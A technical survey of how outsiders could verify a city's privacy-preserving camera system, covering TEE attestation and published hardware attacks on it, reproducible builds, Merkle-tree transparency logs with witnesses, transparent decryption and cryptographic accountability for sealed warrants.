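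*Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses a similar conflict, in which developers want to certify their software without showing it to anyone. It recommends that a neutral third party host the machines, since a developer who hosts them could forge certificates. Cloud providers are natural candidates because they control access tightly and often keep their locations secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* accepts this reasoning for most purposes, but estimates that an attack with portable TEE.fail equipment costs about $1,000 and takes about 15 minutes. Only the data centre's access controls protect the keys from such an attack, and an insider may already be past them.

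### Attacks published in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest physical attack, which doesn't need a stolen key. The attacker installs a device made from $159 worth of parts, which takes minutes, and can then do the rest in software without returning to the machine.

DDRop exploits the fact that server processors can check whether data in memory is properly encrypted, but not whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues use a device that makes the processor treat old data as current, which is a rollback inside the memory itself. On Intel TDX, they replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The processor then used its real key to sign a report containing the false measurement, so Intel had no stolen key to revoke.

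They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data, so that the victim noticed nothing. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the debug-mode attack worked only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger mode does not prevent the false measurement.

This is a serious problem for enclaves that act as custodians, because they use attestation to decide which new machine gets a share. An operator could start a rogue program with a false measurement, report an enclave as broken, and offer the rogue program as its replacement. After five replacements, the operator would hold a quorum. The devices for five machines would cost $795 in parts. Refreshing the shares would not help, because the rogue programs would take part in the refresh.

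According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited. Intel and AMD again consider the attack outside their threat models, and no simple software patch can stop it. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might reach a server through insiders, tampering before delivery, or a government that compels access. The last is particularly relevant to a surveillance archive.

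Some attacks need no physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers one that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host can change the server's startup firmware so that SEV-SNP reports successful initialisation even though a central part of its protection is missing. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The method worked every time. AMD has issued firmware updates, so a verifier should reject reports from machines with older firmware.

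Attestation can also fail at the connection between the verifier and the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. In the city's case, cameras could accept a valid report and still send their footage to the wrong machine.

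### New hardware

In November 2026, AMD announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical tampering and stops the chip from starting. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says samples are expected in the second half of 2027. The chips are for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, not general-purpose servers. The sensors would probably not have stopped DDRop, because they guard the back of the processor, while the attacks above target its connection to the memory. AMD cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof.

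Intel is also phasing out SGX and will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing SGX machines will get security updates until the early 2030s, according to IT之家's *英特尔 SGX 时代进入倒计时，Diamond Rapids 成最后一代支持的至强处理器*, and Intel plans better attestation for TDX. SGX enclaves currently sign TDX reports, so Intel presumably has to replace those enclaves. A city that buys enclave hardware now should expect to move its custodians' shares to another technology within the life of the camera network.

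### Proving who controls a machine

Processors can't withstand tampering by someone who opens the case, so several newer schemes add evidence about who has the machine. The outsider then has to trust whoever supplies this evidence as well as the chip maker.

**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)**, by Rezabek and colleagues, uses the TPM in a cloud provider's server as a second source of evidence. The TPM uses a key certified by the provider to sign hashes of the software the machine has started. The verifier compares these with the processor's report, which contains hashes of some of the same software. An attacker might run the enclave at home and submit a TPM statement from an uncompromised cloud server. To prevent this, the version for customers who rent a whole server puts a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key into the processor's report. That key works only if the server has started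 the expected software.

DCEA assumes that the cloud provider does not tamper with its own hardware, because a scandal would harm it more than tampering could benefit it. This is plausible for attacks that benefit the provider, but less convincing if a government orders the provider to cooperate and keep quiet, since it then risks a penalty for refusing and may never face the scandal.

**Platform Ownership Endorsements.** *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a simpler scheme, which uses a signed statement that the machine with a given identification number belongs to a given owner. The verifier looks for the same number in the attestation evidence. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider, or a company acting for them, not Intel, and verifiers must decide for themselves which signers to trust.

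An endorsement can also become outdated. There is no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If the owner sells the server after one year, the endorsement could remain valid for another four unless the owner resets the machine's identity or revokes the signer's certificate. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter lifetimes.

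An endorsement in the city's name would worry the city's critics, because it would prove that the party they suspect owns the machine. They should look for an owner with no interest in the footage, and check that the signer is not the city either.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the same idea to processors from several makers. Any organisation can issue and revoke certificates for the unique numbers of the processors it controls. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX and 5.5 on SGX. The DCEA paper reports about 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. Either delay is negligible for a camera that checks the server once an hour. The bigger practical advantage of TEE Anchor is that a court or university can use it without a cloud provider's cooperation.

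A key stolen from another machine fails this check because Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor number. Sakurai argues that the check also helps against redirected connections. If the report contains the server's certificate, an attacker can redirect the data only with a private key that has leaked from an enclave. Sakurai assumes that such a leak requires a physical attack. TEE Anchor does not protect against anyone who can physically reach the certified machines, including the organisation's own staff. An organisation that carried out DDRop on its own server would still have a valid certificate and report.

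Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keep a shared, append-only register of processors and their locations. Members can visit a machine in person, and adding one to the register takes a majority vote. Sakurai considers this costly compared with a certificate. For a public camera network, the cost may be worth it, because outsiders would not have to trust any single organisation about where the server is.

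### Apple's hardware ledger

Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other devices to handle themselves. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in June 2026 that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple had previously used only its own hardware and buildings, so it had to address who controls the machines.

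Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system to protect against tampering in the supply chain. Such a ledger can expose a key from a machine that was never part of the system, because that machine has no entry. If someone adds a rogue machine, no one can secretly remove its entry later.

The second measure applies to components that could leak user data if compromised. Their software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's hardware is not enough to forge it. But both attestations have to come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could present an attestation from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did with Nvidia's.

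Besides using enclaves, Apple includes all the software, from the firmware to the applications, among the components that outsiders must be able to verify. It promises to publish every binary and give researchers access to live machines. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer of 2026.

An outsider now has to trust Apple to keep the ledger correctly and approve only harmless software, since Apple's devices accept only what Apple has approved. The outsider also has to trust Google's staff not to tamper with listed machines, because a ledger entry identifies a server but can't show what someone has attached to its memory. If the city copied this design, it would take Apple's place, so somebody else should keep the ledger, and the cameras should refuse software that only the city has approved.

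### Where to put the machines

The schemes compared here differ mainly in whom they ask outsiders to believe.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What outsiders have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider | It does not attack its own servers, even under orders |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, or a company acting for it | The signer is honest and the machine has not changed hands |
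| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines | It guards them well and revokes certificates promptly |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of its members | Most of them check carefully and do not collude |
| Apple's design | Apple, with hardware vendors as further roots of trust | Apple keeps the ledger honestly and Google's staff leave the servers alone |

The city's custodians, such as the court, the university and the bar association, could divide this trust by each keeping an enclave on their own premises and certifying its processor with TEE Anchor. Physical attackers would then need to reach machines at five institutions to get a quorum, and the city would have no access to any of those machines. A bar association's office is easier to break into than a Google data centre, but bribing one technician would no longer give an attacker access to enough machines.

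The detector can't be spread across machines in this way, because it needs whole frames in one machine's memory. Whoever hosts that machine can attack it without any custodian's help, so the city should use a host that its critics have agreed to.

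## How can outsiders check that the running program is the one that was reviewed?

Attestation gives an outsider the hash of the running program, but a hash only identifies a file. *Attestable Audit* points out that if the program is secret, the outsider learns only that something with this hash is running. To learn more, the outsider has to connect the hash to code that people have read.

For the city's violence detector, that takes five steps:

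1. The city publishes the source code, and reviewers read it.
2. Outsiders compile the code and get exactly the same program file as the city. A build process that allows this is called reproducible.
3. The city enters the file's hash in a public log from which nobody can secretly remove anything.
4. The server's processor measures the program it has loaded and signs the result.
5. Each camera looks for the signed measurement in the log and refuses to send footage to an unlisted program.

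If the build isn't reproducible, the program can contain a frame-saving function that doesn't appear in the source code. Without the log, the city can show reviewers one version and secretly run another. If the cameras don't check the log, a journalist might still discover an unlisted program, but only after the program has received footage.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

Compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler stores the time or a folder name. Developers have to remove such differences before outsiders can compare files. According to The Go Blog, an exact match between the published file and one compiled from the source proves that the published file has no backdoor that is missing from the source, and nobody has to inspect the compiled code. The compiler and tools for Google's programming language Go, known together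 as a toolchain, have been perfectly reproducible since version 1.21.0. Outsiders could reproduce earlier versions only with a lot of effort, and probably no one did.

agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes such a check by a developer who does not work for Google. The developer's service, Source Spotter, downloads the source code of each new toolchain, compiles it, and compares the hash with the one in Google's public log. By late October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since version 1.21.0.

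Google signs the macOS toolchains with a private key, so Source Spotter has to strip the signatures before comparing. The developer used Google's code for this and at first could not say whether it might also strip out a backdoor. Google had also built one toolchain for ARM processors with the wrong setting, so the usual procedure produced a different file. A mismatch can therefore result from an innocent mistake, and someone has to investigate each one.

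Google's log does not list the source archives that Source Spotter compiles, so Google could have put a backdoor in the toolchain and sent the matching source code to Source Spotter alone. The hashes would have matched, but everyone else would have read a clean version of the source. Source Spotter now publishes the hash of every archive it uses so that others can compare it with the hash of their own copy. For the same reason, the city should log the hash of the source code as well as the hash of the program.

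The detector also needs an operating system, and this part has become easier to check. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. According to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, Debian has enforced this since 9 May. Its software blocks new packages that fail the check from the testing branch, where Debian prepares its next release. Gevers (2026), a member of the release team, wrote in a follow-up message that there will be exceptions, hopefully fewer over time. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, runs a service that independently rebuilds Debian's official packages.

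Even if the developer makes no mistakes, a distributor can break the match between the reviewed program and the running one. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messenger Signal. Outsiders should therefore compare their own build with the file that actually runs, rather than the one on the developer's website.

A violence detector also contains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that the source code does not show. Someone could train the network to flag a particular person's face as violence, and the system would record that person everywhere. So the log has to include the hash of the weights too, and reviewers have to test the network as well as read the code.

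### How a Merkle tree protects a log

A camera must be able to find one entry in the log without downloading the whole log, and any change to old entries must be detectable. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

Suppose the log contains four releases of the detector, with hashes 12, 7, 30 and 4. Our toy hash function combines two numbers by doubling the left one, adding three times the right one, and keeping the remainder after division by 101.

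- 12 and 7 give 24 + 21 = 45.
- 30 and 4 give 60 + 12 = 72.
- 45 and 72 give 90 + 216 = 306, which leaves 3.

The last number, 3, is the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

**Inclusion proof.** A camera has received the measurement 30 from the server and needs to check whether it is in the log. The operator sends the camera two numbers, 4 and 45. The camera combines 30 with 4 to get 72, then 45 with 72 to get 3, which matches the signed root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is 640 bytes long.

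**Consistency proof.** The city adds two releases with the hashes 9 and 20, which combine to 78. The new root is 2·3 + 3·78 = 240, which leaves 38. Anyone who remembers the old root, 3, needs only the 78 to calculate 38, and so knows that the first four entries are unchanged. If the city had replaced the 30 with a 31, those four entries would combine to 9 and the new root would be 50. To present 50 as a continuation of 3, the city would need a number that combines with 3 to give 50. With the toy formula that number is 82, but nobody knows how to find one for a real hash function. (If the old number of entries is not a power of two, the proof contains a few more hashes.)

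### Split views and witnesses

These proofs do not stop the city from keeping two logs. It could show the cameras outside a newspaper's office a log with an extra release that saves every frame, and show everybody else a log without it. Each log would grow correctly and all its proofs would be valid. This is called a split view, and detecting it requires comparing checkpoints from both logs.

Apple forbids split views in its rules for logs of website certificates, but a rule helps only if someone notices violations. Since 2017, the developer of Source Spotter has found numerous certificate logs that broke the rules.

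Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. Once a witness has signed a checkpoint of the public log, the city can't give it a valid proof for the secret one. Cameras accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

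Filippo Valsorda, who runs the software maintenance organisation Geomys, added witnesses to a small public log of encryption keys in 2025. Collecting the witnesses' signatures delays each new checkpoint by less than a second. A witness stores only one checkpoint per log, so it is inexpensive to run. The client can check the signatures offline, which matters for cameras because the city controls their network and could block any connection to outsiders. The signatures also include a time, so people monitoring the log can tell if the operator is hiding new entries by showing them an old checkpoint.

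How many dishonest witnesses it takes to make a split view possible depends on what the public sees. Valsorda's software accepts a checkpoint with signatures from two of three witnesses. If the public also sees only two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. It signs both logs, while one honest witness sees only the secret log and the other only the public one. In general, if the cameras require *q* signatures, the public sees *m*, and there are *n* witnesses, a split view needs at least

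*q* + *m* − *n*

dishonest witnesses. If the public insists on all three signatures, that number rises from one to two. Valsorda gives a similar example with ten witnesses. If clients need only three signatures, monitors must regularly see at least eight, because otherwise two logs could circulate without any witness having signed both.

In Valsorda's demonstration, Geomys runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, so it could create a split view alone unless the public waits for all three signatures. The city should not run any of the witnesses itself. The custodians would be a better choice, since outsiders have to examine their independence anyway.

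### Witness networks in 2026

Public witnesses exist, but few of them promise reliable service. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers with open-source hardware and software, that people around the world look after. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it, so a city counting separate parties has something closer to one witness than to 15. Transparency.dev acknowledges that the network needs more independent operators.

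TrustFabric also runs witnesses in the cloud. Google offers some for development and others for staging, the last test before full service, and is still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that failures do not page anyone. The Witness Network, a separate project, keeps an open list of logs that witnesses automatically start serving. Sigsum, a logging system for signed hashes, builds witness signatures into its log design.

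A city can therefore get witness signatures for free, but mostly from services whose operators advise against relying on them. If the cameras send footage only when they receive fresh signatures, an outage at a few volunteers' servers stops the detector. If they send footage without them, the city can avoid the check at any time by causing an outage. Witnesses run by several custodians, with a threshold low enough to tolerate a failure or two, would ease this problem, as long as the public still sees nearly all the signatures.

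### How far the deployed systems go

In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda explains that the Go checksum database, a public log, stores the hash of each version of a package when someone first uses it, then gives every user the same hash. Go's tools automatically check downloaded toolchains against the log, so even if an attacker backdoored a toolchain for only one victim, its hash would have to appear there. The log does not show whether the code is safe, so if the copy first recorded was malicious, everyone gets the same malicious copy.

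Google leaves more of the checking to phone owners. Google (2023) introduced a log that lets people confirm that a Pixel phone's system is official. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry contains the release's name and a hash of the data the phone uses to verify its system at startup. Someone who stole Google's signing key could sign a malicious system but would also need access to the separate logging process to log it. Google audits the code before logging a release, so owners still rely on Google's judgement that the code is safe.

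Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extended this to many of its Android apps and to updatable parts of the operating system, for software released after 1 May 2026. Google explains that a signature shows where a program came from, but not that the company meant to release it. For example, an internal test version or a program signed by a dishonest employee can have a valid signature. Anyone can use the log to detect a special version made for one user, but somebody has to run the verification tool on that user's phone.

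Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* comes closest to the design the city needs. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only log. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators usually use to log in and inspect a machine. Only predefined types of logs and statistics can leave the servers.

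| System | What the log covers | Who checks it | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | Packages and toolchains | Go's tools, automatically | The full source code |
| Pixel firmware log | Factory images | Owners who choose to | The images, while Google audits the code |
| Private Cloud Compute | All code on the servers | The user's device, automatically | All the programs and part of the source code |

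Researchers can calculate the hash of the published program file, so Apple does not have to publish all its source code for this check to work. Reading machine code is much slower than reading source code, so Apple provides tools, described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, that let researchers start a release on a Mac, modify it and watch what it does. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. It has also published the source code of the component that makes the device reject unlisted servers.

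Researchers may have to wait to examine the programs themselves. Apple promises to publish each one within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore process people's requests for almost three months before any outsider could examine it. The log would preserve the evidence, but the program would already have processed the data. A city could require its cameras to run a release only after it has been public for 30 days, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes. Each exception would need a public reason, because operators could otherwise avoid the full wait by calling every release urgent.

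Private Cloud Compute is also designed to prevent anyone from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. An outside company's relay hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns servers receives no information identifying the user. The city can't easily copy this protection, because someone who wants to watch a newspaper's entrance knows which camera points at it, and the footage itself reveals the place.

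The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls over the process that prepares the servers for use, for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Apple applies the same core requirements to its newer servers in Google's data centres.

### What if the vendor keeps its code secret?

Apple can afford to publish its programs because it earns its money elsewhere. A company that sells surveillance software will probably object that publication helps competitors copy its product and criminals evade the detector, so a city that insists on open code may find few bidders.

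*Attestable Audit*, published in October 2026, proposes checking secret code with two public programs that run in enclaves. One, the builder, compiles the secret source code and certifies which program it produced. The other, the auditor, examines the same source code and certifies the results.

Suppose the vendor's source code has the hash 41, its build settings have the hash 8, and the finished program has the measurement 77.

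| Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Builder's certificate | Source 41, settings 8, program 77 |
| Auditor's certificate | Source 41, settings 8, the tests performed and their results |
| Report from the city's server | Program 77 |

A journalist checks all three signatures and compares the numbers. If the vendor had sent the auditor a cleaner version of the code, with hash 52, the two certificates would not match. If the city were running a different program, its measurement would not be 77. The journalist needs the builder's and auditor's code to confirm that both work as they should, but never sees the vendor's code.

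The most useful test for the city would be taint analysis, which follows sensitive data through a program to see where it can go. The auditor could look for any path by which raw frames reach the disk or the network unencrypted. *Attestable Audit* lists this kind of test among its applications, along with automated AI reviews and checking mathematical proofs.

The vendor decides which certificates to show, so it could run 50 audits and present the only one that found nothing. *Attestable Audit* therefore advises outsiders to specify in advance which audits they require. Even then, a vendor that knows the auditor's rules or the AI reviewer's instructions can privately try different ways of hiding a leak until one passes. A proof that the program has no path for leaks would be much harder to get around, but its value depends on whether its definition of "path" is broad enough to include crash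 files and timing.

The certificates also depend on the builder's and auditor's enclaves, which again need a neutral host. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, would avoid this dependence on hardware. But they need more computing resources as the computation being proved becomes more complex, and *Attestable Audit* describes them as impractical for compiling or extensively testing large programs.

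An audit can also miss code that the program loads later. If the detector uses a shared library on the server, the city can replace the library without changing the detector's hash. So the server's attestation must cover the libraries too.

Only part of the proposal exists so far. The prototype runs in Intel's SGX, checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with a security tool called Bandit, and produces a signed certificate. These checks fall far short of showing that a commercial video system has no hidden way to send out its frames.

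In the meantime, the city could ask experts acceptable to its critics to read the vendor's code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the code's hash. The builder's certificate would then connect the code they read to the program on the server. Outsiders would have to trust the experts' judgement, but not the vendor's claim that it had installed the version they read.

### What a log cannot catch

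A log records a malicious release but does not stop it. If the city adds a detector that saves every frame to the log, the cameras will find the entry and still send their footage. The city could prevent this by having the cameras also require signatures from several independent reviewers, so that a new release needs a quorum just as an opening does. The reviewers would then have to read every update, including urgent ones.

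Somebody has to read the log's entries, even if the signatures are optional. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody restores. Transparency.dev points out that witnesses don't do this reading, because they check that a log is consistent and ignore what its entries contain. Many Go users have an interest in its code, but there may be nobody outside the vendor with an interest in the code of one city's detector. The city would probably have to pay reviewers and let someone else choose them.

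A corrupted compiler can add a backdoor to every program it compiles, including new versions of itself, even when their source code is clean, so careful readers of the source can miss it. Everyone who uses that compiler builds the same corrupted file, so their matching results appear to confirm that the file is sound. To guard against this, the developer of Source Spotter compiled an old version of Go, written in C, with two different C compilers on two versions of Linux. After several further steps, every route produced an identical toolchain. To escape this check, a backdoor would have had to exist in both compilers and have the same effect in each.

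The cameras are harder to check. In Apple's system, the device that rejects unlisted servers belongs to the person whose data it protects, whereas the city owns its cameras. The log limits where a camera sends footage only if the camera's own software checks it. A camera could send a second stream to another address without checking the log, and the detector's attestation report would still be valid. Logging the camera software and requiring attestation from each camera would help, although cheap cameras may lack the hardware for attestation.

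## Can outsiders see every time the gate is opened, and for what?

Even if the city runs exactly the program that reviewers read, five custodians could use it to open one recording a year or a thousand a day. To know which, outsiders need a log of the openings. If the city keeps that log, an official can hide an opening by not writing it down. Transparent decryption prevents this by requiring a log entry before a recording can be opened.

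### No decryption without an entry

Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, describe a minimal version. Each custodian is an automatic process that stores only three things: its key share, a signing key, and the latest root of a public log. An opening works as follows:

1. The police enter a request for one encrypted recording in the log.
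2. They send each custodian the request, the log's new root, an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof for the log.
3. The custodian checks both proofs, using the root it has stored. If either is wrong, it refuses.
4. If both are correct, it returns its partial result and stores the new root.

The log can be a Merkle tree like the one used for software releases. Its operator doesn't have to be honest, because the custodians check everything it sends them.

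Anyone can also send a custodian a random number, which the custodian signs together with its latest root. As with attestation, this prevents the operator from passing on an old signature. The person then asks the operator for the entries behind that root. If the operator refuses, or the entries don't match the root, Cheval and colleagues advise people to assume that someone has decrypted their data.

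One suggested use is an app for sharing an encrypted location with chosen friends. The user encrypted the location, so they can recognise it in the log and check whether and when the friends looked. Someone who walks past a street camera doesn't know which encrypted clips show them, so the city would have to log the camera and the time as well.

### What the automated proof covers

Cheval and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on cryptographic protocols and can prove that none exist in its model. They proved that if an honest person encrypts a secret, somebody else later learns it, and the person who encrypted it then gets access to a log that passes the checks, that log contains the request for the secret.

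In the model, the attacker controls the public network and acts as both the log operator and whoever requests the decryption, but cannot break the encryption or the hash function.

ProVerif often runs forever on a protocol that involves a structure as complicated as a Merkle tree, so Cheval and colleagues split the proof into two parts. They proved seven properties of the tree, for example that an entry stays in it when new ones arrive. Separately, they proved that the protocol is secure with any log that has these properties. Each part took less than two seconds. Earlier automated proofs of similar protocols had replaced the tree with a simple list or a trusted database.

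The result assumes the custodians behave correctly. The model also leaves out threshold decryption and gives the whole key to one custodian. With nine custodians, the city could show five of them a log with the request and the other four a log without it. Someone who asks one of the four would get a genuine signature on the log that omits the request.

The arithmetic is the same as for witnesses. If all the custodians are honest, a person must ask five of them to be sure of reaching one who took part in the opening. Each dishonest custodian raises that number by one, so with four dishonest custodians the person must ask all nine.

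### Public records of secret investigations

A log entry that names the camera and the time could warn a suspect. United States courts face a similar problem when they order technology companies to hand over users' data. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) explains that judges often seal these orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them. Companies are often forbidden to tell the user. The paper also cites the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

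Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed that each sealed order have a public cover sheet with general information about the case. Frankle and colleagues build on this idea with cryptographic commitments. A commitment hides its content, but whoever made it can't later claim that it contained something else.

The small numbers from earlier can show how a Pedersen commitment, a well-known type, works. Suppose a judge lets the police open a recording from camera 5. The judge picks a random number, 4, and publishes 2⁵ · 3⁴ ≡ 9 · 12 = 108 ≡ 16 (mod 23). Nobody can tell from the 16 which camera it was, because each camera number from 0 to 10 gives 16 with exactly one random number. To claim later that the order was for camera 6, the judge would have to know which power of 3 equals 2 modulo 23, which nobody can work out when the numbers are of realistic size.

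The police then commit to the camera in their request. They also use 5, but with the random number 7, and publish 2⁵ · 3⁷ = 9 · 2 = 18. To compare the two commitments, anyone can divide 18 by the judge's 16, which gives 4 modulo 23. If the cameras are the same, the powers of 2 cancel and only a power of 3 remains, here 3³. The police know the exponent, 7 − 4 = 3, because the judge gave them the random number 4 along with the order. They can use a Schnorr proof to show that they know the exponent without revealing it or the camera.

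Frankle and colleagues' implementation uses hashes and a more general kind of zero-knowledge proof. In their design, three parties post to a public ledger:

- The judge posts a commitment to each order, with at least the date on which the seal expires.
- The police post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches a judge's order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it delivered, with a proof that it stayed within the order.

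When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. The police can't produce a valid proof for a forged order, because no judge has posted a commitment to it. This relies on the courts following the protocol. Frankle and colleagues assume that the courts do, but that police and companies may cheat.

A proof that points to one order reveals which judge approved the request and when. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of the last 1,000 orders, without revealing which. In a district with few surveillance orders, just learning that a local judge has approved one could alert a criminal group, so a judge can also sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts.

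Each proof is 287 bytes long. On a computer with 16 cores, creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Checking a match with one particular order took a few milliseconds, and checking a match with one of 1,000 orders took about a third of a second. This would be fast enough for a city that opens a few recordings a day. The system also needs a one-time setup like the Zcash ceremony, and Frankle and colleagues want several institutions to run it together.

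### Adding up secret numbers

The public may also want national totals that no single court knows, such as the number of orders in drug cases. Frankle and colleagues let judges calculate these totals without telling one another their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 regional appeal courts.

With only three appeal courts, a judge who has issued 14 orders could send them 5, 20 and −11, which add up to 14. A judge with 3 orders could send 8, −9 and 4. Each appeal court adds the numbers it receives, and the three publish 13, 11 and −7, which add up to 17, the correct total. Real systems use remainders, as in Shamir's scheme, so that the shares don't reveal the size of the figures. The judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one appeal court is honest and nobody has broken into its server.

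For 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. When the judges did the whole calculation among themselves, it took almost eight minutes for 300 of them. Questions about thresholds, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes in the largest tests. Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one computer, so a real network would add delays. Such delays hardly matter for statistics that come out once or twice a year.

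A city with one court can just count how many times the gate is opened. The method would be more useful in a country with hundreds of camera networks and courts that don't want to share their files.

### The audit trail in the KASTEL protocol

In Frankle and colleagues' design, a company that holds readable data can still give it to the police without posting anything. Fetzer and colleagues criticise this, and in their KASTEL protocol the committee decrypts nothing without a request on the ledger.

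Each request contains the full warrant, encrypted so that only the auditor can read it, and an extract that everybody can read. The request also contains a proof that both come from the same warrant and that a judge signed it. The police therefore can't publish an extract from a harmless warrant while using a different warrant.

A fixed rule, the transparency function, determines what the extract contains, which might include the number of people under surveillance, the months covered and the name of the court. A second rule, the policy function, blocks warrants that are too broad, such as those that cover the same person for more than 12 months.

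Anyone can add up the extracts, and a sudden jump in the number of people under surveillance would be a sign of abuse. The totals include requests whose results the police never collected, so they can be slightly too high.

The auditor can also prove facts about the full warrants. For example, the auditor could show a parliament that none of last year's warrants concerned a certain politician, without revealing whom they did concern. A corrupt auditor could leak every warrant but could not prove a false statement about them. Fetzer and colleagues suggest dividing the auditor's role among several parties.

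The people under surveillance normally never find out. The police change the appearance of each encrypted secret before they post it, so its owner can't recognise it on the ledger.

| Design | What happens if the police post nothing | What the public sees | Who can find out whose data it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent decryption | The custodians refuse | Every request | The person who encrypted the data |
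| Frankle and colleagues | A dishonest company can still deliver the data | Commitments, expiry dates and totals | The public, if the judge opens the order after the seal expires |
| KASTEL protocol | The committee refuses | Extracts of the warrants | The auditor |

These records show the stated purpose of an opening, but not how people use the footage afterwards. Police investigating a burglary may get a warrant for an evening's footage of everyone who walked down the street. If an officer then uses that footage to find out who attended a political meeting, the log will still list the burglary as the purpose.

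### What may the system look for?

Many monitoring systems search automatically for items on a secret list, and a record of openings doesn't show what is on the list. Suppose the city's cameras look for the number plates of stolen cars. The city can't publish the list without warning the thieves, but a secret list could also include journalists' plates.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Apple's 2021 plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in users' photo collections. Bellare explains in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that Apple would compare fingerprints of a user's photos with fingerprints of the known images, and would learn of matches only once their number exceeded a threshold. Photos that didn't match would stay hidden from Apple, and users would not learn what was on the list.

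Critics objected that private hash matching systems create risks to security, privacy and free expression. In response, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three checks that work with existing systems.

**Outside groups certify the list**, and anyone can verify that they have approved it. In the city, the data protection office and the bar association could inspect the number plates and sign a hash of the list, and the cameras could reject a list without both signatures. The groups would have to find out why each car is on the list, since a number plate doesn't show whether its owner is a thief or a reporter.

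**The operator proves that certain lawful content is not on the list.** It can do this without revealing the list. In a simple version, the city turns each number plate into a number and raises it to a secret power, say 3, modulo 23. If the list contains 4 and 9, the city publishes 18 (4³) and 16 (9³). It also publishes 8 (2³), which commits it to the exponent. For a newspaper's car with the number 13, the city publishes 12 (13³) and a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same exponent as for the 8. The 12 is not among the values published for the list, so the car is not on it. Outsiders can't test other cars themselves, because they don't know the exponent.

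The city shouldn't answer such questions from everybody, because a thief could ask about a stolen car and learn from a refusal that the police are looking for it. It could agree in advance on a set of cars, such as those of newspapers and opposition parties, and publish proofs for all of them whenever the list changes.

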